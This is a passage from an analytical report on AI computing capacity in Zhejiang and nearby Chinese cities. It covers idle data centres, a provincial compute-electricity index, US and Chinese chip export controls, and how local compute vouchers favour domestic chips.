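Use varies widely around this average. The best-run centres with around 1,000 cards are 60 to 85% used, 郭 reports, but most of those that are state-owned or in western China are only 25 to 45% used. Most centres with fewer than 500 cards lose money in price wars. The telecom operators are profitable overall, while local state-owned platforms and smaller private centres hold most of the idle machines. Centres with lesser-known chip brands suffer most, because customers would have to adapt their software to those chips.

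Distance also limits what a computing centre can be used for. Data can take up to 100 milliseconds to travel between Shanghai and some distant centres, which is too long for self-driving cars and awkward for other services that need an immediate response. China Mobile aims for a delay of 5 milliseconds anywhere in Zhejiang. Shorter delays give Jiaxing an advantage over cheaper sites in the west, particularly as demand shifts from training models, which can happen far away, to running them for customers.

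Local governments are partly to blame. 赛格大道 argues that they judge projects by the money invested and the number of racks installed, whereas AI companies care about the price of a card-hour and the cost of running a model. Officials can therefore meet all their targets even if hardly anyone rents the centre.

Zhejiang's surplus is mainly in general-purpose computing, according to *浙江首次发布算电指数* (胡, 张 and 王, 2026). Some small and medium data centres opened without a clear market, and their electricity use has barely grown. General-purpose machines provide at most 4% of the province's computing speed, but they perform far fewer operations per server than AI machines, so they could still fill many buildings.

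### An index of electricity and a limit on building

On 27 October 2026 State Grid's Zhejiang company published the first "compute-electricity index" (算电指数), developed with provincial departments. The index combines data from the company's 198 computing-centre customers on electricity use, the supply capacity they have applied for, green power, computing capacity and investment. A value above 100% means the industry is expanding.

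| Area | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 110.87% | 110.57% | 101.68% |
| Hangzhou | Not reported | 102.77% | 100.22% |
| Jiaxing | 233.54% | 147.43% | 110.63% |

Growth has almost stopped in Hangzhou, which stood at 86.22% in 2023, and has dropped sharply in Jiaxing. The index is a poor measure of idle capacity because it includes investment and applications for more power, so a new centre can raise it before it has any customers. A fall could mean that demand was weak or that companies were not allowed to build.

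胡, 张 and 王 cite policy as an important reason for the 2026 slowdown in electricity use. The province has ruled that, in principle, nobody may build a new large or very large computing centre outside the national hub locations, though this wording leaves room for exceptions. China's usual definition of a large data centre starts at 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 7.5 megawatts in all. China Telecom's Hangzhou centre drew roughly that much in June.

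The rule is stricter than the national policy behind it. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), a national plan to cut data centres' energy use, gives hub locations priority for new large centres but does not ban them elsewhere. Under the plan, cities should in principle stop planning large new centres if their existing ones have been open for more than a year and are less than half full.

That test uses rack occupancy, the share of racks with equipment in them, which is a poor guide to how much the equipment is used. According to 郭, large clusters commonly have over 70% of their racks filled while their servers are only 25 to 40% used, so a city full of such clusters would easily pass the test.

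Jiaxing is a national hub city, so the provincial rule steers large projects there. Hangzhou can still replace old machines with faster ones or build smaller centres, and the minimum project size for its interest refund is well below the limit. The province's digital plan for 2026 to 2030, *“十五五”数字浙江建设规划* (2026), still calls for building computing capacity "moderately ahead" of demand. It also provides for a single platform to monitor capacity and help move work between cities and industries. The province could use this platform to see which centres are idle before approving more.

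## Export controls and the higher subsidy for Chinese chips

The AI chips most in demand in Zhejiang come from the American company Nvidia. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government has discouraged Chinese companies from buying them since 2025. Hangzhou and Wenzhou subsidise computing on Chinese chips at a higher rate than computing on foreign chips.

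### Washington and Beijing restrict the same chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has tightened the limits unevenly. It issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China for a 25% fee.

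The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. US officials now decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips up to roughly the H200's level. Previously, they presumed that they would refuse. An exporter may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples first. Nvidia's B300 is too powerful to qualify, so the B300 servers on sale in China in 2026 very probably arrived without a licence.

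The conditions are awkward for a computing centre that rents to the public, because its customers may change every week. The exporter has to list the buyer's remote users in China, and the buyer has to screen its customers. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. A start-up in Hangzhou is therefore most likely to get access to a licensed H200 through Alibaba Cloud.

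Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Beijing wants to depend less on that ecosystem. In autumn 2025 its regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

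The sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country. If it applies in Zhejiang, a builder that accepts Hangzhou's interest refund might have to buy only Chinese chips. The guidance probably would not cover a centre just because its customers use vouchers, since that money goes to the customers.

Beijing also held back the H200s that Washington had approved. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James,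 2026).

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, after sales of 2.4 billion dollars in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

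Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but the US government restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing than about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the government said it wanted to stop companies using third countries to get round the existing limits. Some Chinese firms may now have to look for computing at home, where they will compete for the same scarce cards.

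Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not settle the dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Ten days later, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the US would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips.

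### What the higher rate is worth

Hangzhou's 2024 measures subsidise up to 30% of a contract for domestic compute and up to 20% for other hardware. Wenzhou's rates are 30% and 10%, under rules from the General Office of the Wenzhou Municipal People's Government. Those rules took effect in October 2025 and cover spending from the start of that year.

Suppose a job costs 1 million yuan on foreign cards. With a Hangzhou voucher at the full rate, the firm pays 800,000. On Chinese cards it would pay 70% of the bill, so it would save money as long as the bill was below 800,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14 million yuan. Domestic compute can cost about 14% more before foreign compute becomes cheaper. In Wenzhou the firm would pay 900,000 yuan on foreign cards, which raises the break-even bill to 900,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29 million yuan, a margin of 29%. These margins apply to the cost of the whole job,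 so a Chinese card that rents for less per hour can still cost more if it takes much longer.

The extra subsidy for domestic compute shrinks on larger contracts because each city limits what a firm can receive in a year. In Hangzhou, it starts to shrink at 26.7 million yuan, where the subsidy for domestic compute reaches the limit, and disappears at 40 million, where the subsidy for foreign compute also reaches it. Wenzhou's limit is lower, so the extra subsidy starts to shrink at 1.67 million yuan and disappears at 5 million.

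| Yearly bill on foreign cards | Extra that domestic compute can cost in Hangzhou | Extra that domestic compute can cost in Wenzhou |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million yuan | 14% | 29% |
| 2 million yuan | 14% | 15% |
| 3 million yuan | 14% | 7% |
| 5 million yuan | 14% | None |
| 25 million yuan | 12% | None |
| 30 million yuan | 7% | None |
| 40 million yuan | None | None |

Wenzhou's preference for Chinese chips is nominally twice as strong as Hangzhou's, but only very small customers get the full benefit. At the July 2026 rent of 200,000 yuan a month, one batch of high-end cards costs 2.4 million yuan a year, and at that size the margin has already fallen to 11%. In both cities, the subsidies give the largest customers, whose orders matter most to chipmakers, no reason to prefer Chinese chips. Developers of multimodal foundation models in Hangzhou may be an exception, because the city can raise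 their subsidy limit.

Some smaller firms in Hangzhou may have no reason to prefer Chinese chips. Those that build on a registered multimodal model can apparently claim the 30% rate on Nvidia cards too. The cloud company usually chooses the chip for firms that pay by the token, so the shift towards token subsidies further weakens the preference for Chinese chips.

Neither city's text defines a Chinese chip. Hangzhou uses the word "domestic" (国产) and Wenzhou uses "independent" (自主), so it is unclear whether a chip designed in China but manufactured abroad qualifies for the higher subsidy. Wenzhou's districts write the detailed rules for claims.

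### The chips in local centres and the cost of switching

The Hangzhou AI Computing Centre in Binjiang uses Huawei's Ascend chips. An early draft of the district's policy, published by the chip-industry site Laoyaoba, described the centre's technology as fully independent without naming Huawei. The draft capped the district's 50% subsidy for the centre's customers at 1 million yuan a year. This subsidy favoured Chinese chips far more strongly than the city's own policy does. On contracts up to 2 million yuan, a firm would save money by using the centre instead of foreign cards with a 20% city voucher, even if the same work cost up to 60% more there before subsidies (0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6).

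Other local suppliers offer several makes of card. Hangzhou Dianzi University, for example, rents out cards from Nvidia, the Beijing chipmaker Moore Threads and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head. Its 2026 price list charges outside users 6 yuan an hour for either Nvidia's A100 or the T-Head card, and 3 yuan for the Moore Threads card. If Hangzhou's vouchers applied there, the T-Head card would be better value than the A100 if it did more than 87.5% as much work an hour. The Moore Threads card would have to do more than about 44% as much, compared with 50% without vouchers. But these are a university's charges, and the A100 dates from 2020, so they are a poor guide to the price of the newest cards.

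A firm that switches chips also has to adapt its software. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running code on its chips. Common tools such as PyTorch also work on several Chinese brands of chip, so a simple program may need few changes. But engineers have to rewrite any code written specifically for Nvidia's chips, then check that the model still gives the right answers and runs fast enough. Free Malaysia Today reports that developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch, even though some Chinese chips rival Nvidia's.

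The cost of moving to Chinese chips varies too much between programs for a typical figure to be useful. As an example, suppose the move takes two engineers three months at 40,000 yuan a month each, or 240,000 yuan in all, and that Chinese and foreign compute cost the same. In Hangzhou, the extra subsidy for domestic compute would cover the move in the first year on contracts between 2.4 million and 38.8 million yuan. In Wenzhou, the range would be 1.2 million to 2.6 million yuan. The subsidy is more likely to cover the move if the firm keeps using the same chips, because it pays for the move once but can claim the higher subsidy every year.

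The free trials and migration help that Binjiang encouraged at its centre would reduce this cost directly. When customers pay by the token, the cloud company can adapt a model to a Chinese chip once and serve thousands of firms with it. This may do more for Chinese chips than asking each start-up to adapt its own models.

### Shanghai and Beijing help suppliers buy Chinese hardware

Shanghai's July 2025 measures provide 600 million yuan of compute vouchers and pay up to 30% of the rent regardless of the chip. Some young companies can get up to 100% for a year. The city favours Chinese hardware through a separate subsidy of up to 10% for building facilities that use independent technology. Hangzhou's interest refund, by contrast, has no chip requirement of its own.

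Shanghai's 2026 call for voucher claims includes sample forms that list Nvidia's A100, H100 and A800 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. These entries are examples and do not prove that any claimant used those cards. The US has restricted exports of the H100 to China since 2022, but the officials who prepared the forms evidently saw no problem with subsidising its use.

The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area also pays up to 30% of the cost of renting computing, whichever chips are used. It separately refunds cloud companies up to 10% of the price of servers with Chinese chips, up to 10 million yuan a year. At the full rate, a Chinese server priced about 11% above a foreign one would cost the same after the refund (1 ÷ 0.9). To qualify, a company must already rent out computing on Chinese chips to at least five firms.

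Beijing's city-wide scheme sets subsidy rates of 10% to 50% by type of project, but its 2026 application guide excludes equipment that national authorities have called unsafe or advised against using. A national warning about an Nvidia chip could therefore end the subsidy for it without any change to the city's rules. A user on the 20% rate would then pay no more for domestic compute than for Nvidia compute, even if the domestic price before the subsidy were 25% higher. At the 50% rate, the domestic price could be twice as high before the user paid more.

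### Relief, industrial policy or competition between cities

The vouchers do not seem to be mainly relief for firms that cannot afford enough computing. Hangzhou opened them to large firms and did not raise the budget when rents climbed. It does subsidise foreign chips, but at a lower rate than Chinese ones, which is an odd way to help a firm whose software needs foreign chips.

The higher subsidy for Chinese chips seems poorly suited to supporting Chinese chipmakers. The gap between the two subsidy rates widened from 10 percentage points in Hangzhou's 2024 measures to 20 in the province's 2025 guidance, which Wenzhou followed, but the yearly limits remove the preference where orders are largest. The money involved is also small. If Hangzhou spent its whole budget on domestic compute at the full rate, the extra 10 points would account for about 83 million yuan (about 12 million dollars) a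 year, or 0.5% of what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in a single quarter.

Hangzhou's 20% subsidy for foreign hardware is also twice the ceiling in the province's guidance. If the city still pays it, it may care more about keeping AI firms than about persuading them to switch chips. The city has a local interest in Chinese chips because Hangzhou-based Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head, but a voucher for any Chinese chip also helps Huawei.

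Competition between cities explains more of the design. Hangzhou, Wenzhou, Shanghai, Nanjing and the Beijing development area all offer most renters subsidies of up to 30%, which suggests that officials copy one another's offers. They also reserve the money for local organisations. Shanghai's offer of free computing for some young companies seems intended to outbid other cities, though the video start-up Qiwan Zhichuang still left for Binjiang. National policy is the more likely reason for the lower subsidy for foreign chips, which competition between cities does not explain.

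The motives could become easier to tell apart when Hangzhou replaces the 2024 measures, which run until the end of 2027. The city would cut its subsidy rate for foreign chips and extend the preference for Chinese ones to large contracts if it were trying to help Chinese chipmakers, but would keep subsidising whatever chips companies wanted if it were competing to attract those companies.

### Whether a rent subsidy can add chips

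Vouchers that cover more of a Hangzhou firm's computing rent cannot bring in H200 chips that the US or Chinese government blocks. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's permission. At about 1 PFLOPS each, they could supply some 600 EFLOPS, about three times Zhejiang's entire computing capacity in October 2026.

Higher rents could encourage chipmakers to produce more domestic cards, but only as fast as they can expand their factories. US limits on chipmaking equipment have held back SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Until production catches up, extra demand from Hangzhou will mostly divert cards from other cities or raise card prices. The industry ministry's September 2026 plan, as reported by CCTV News, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030, about six times the level at the end of 2025, and calls for more work to adapt computing facilities to Chinese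 chips.

In the meantime, vouchers can increase the amount of computing firms do by bringing idle Chinese cards into use. A higher subsidy gives customers more reason to adapt their software to these cards, but it works less well for the smallest firms. On a 500,000 yuan contract, Hangzhou's extra 10 percentage points come to 50,000 yuan, about a fifth of what the two engineers in the example would cost.
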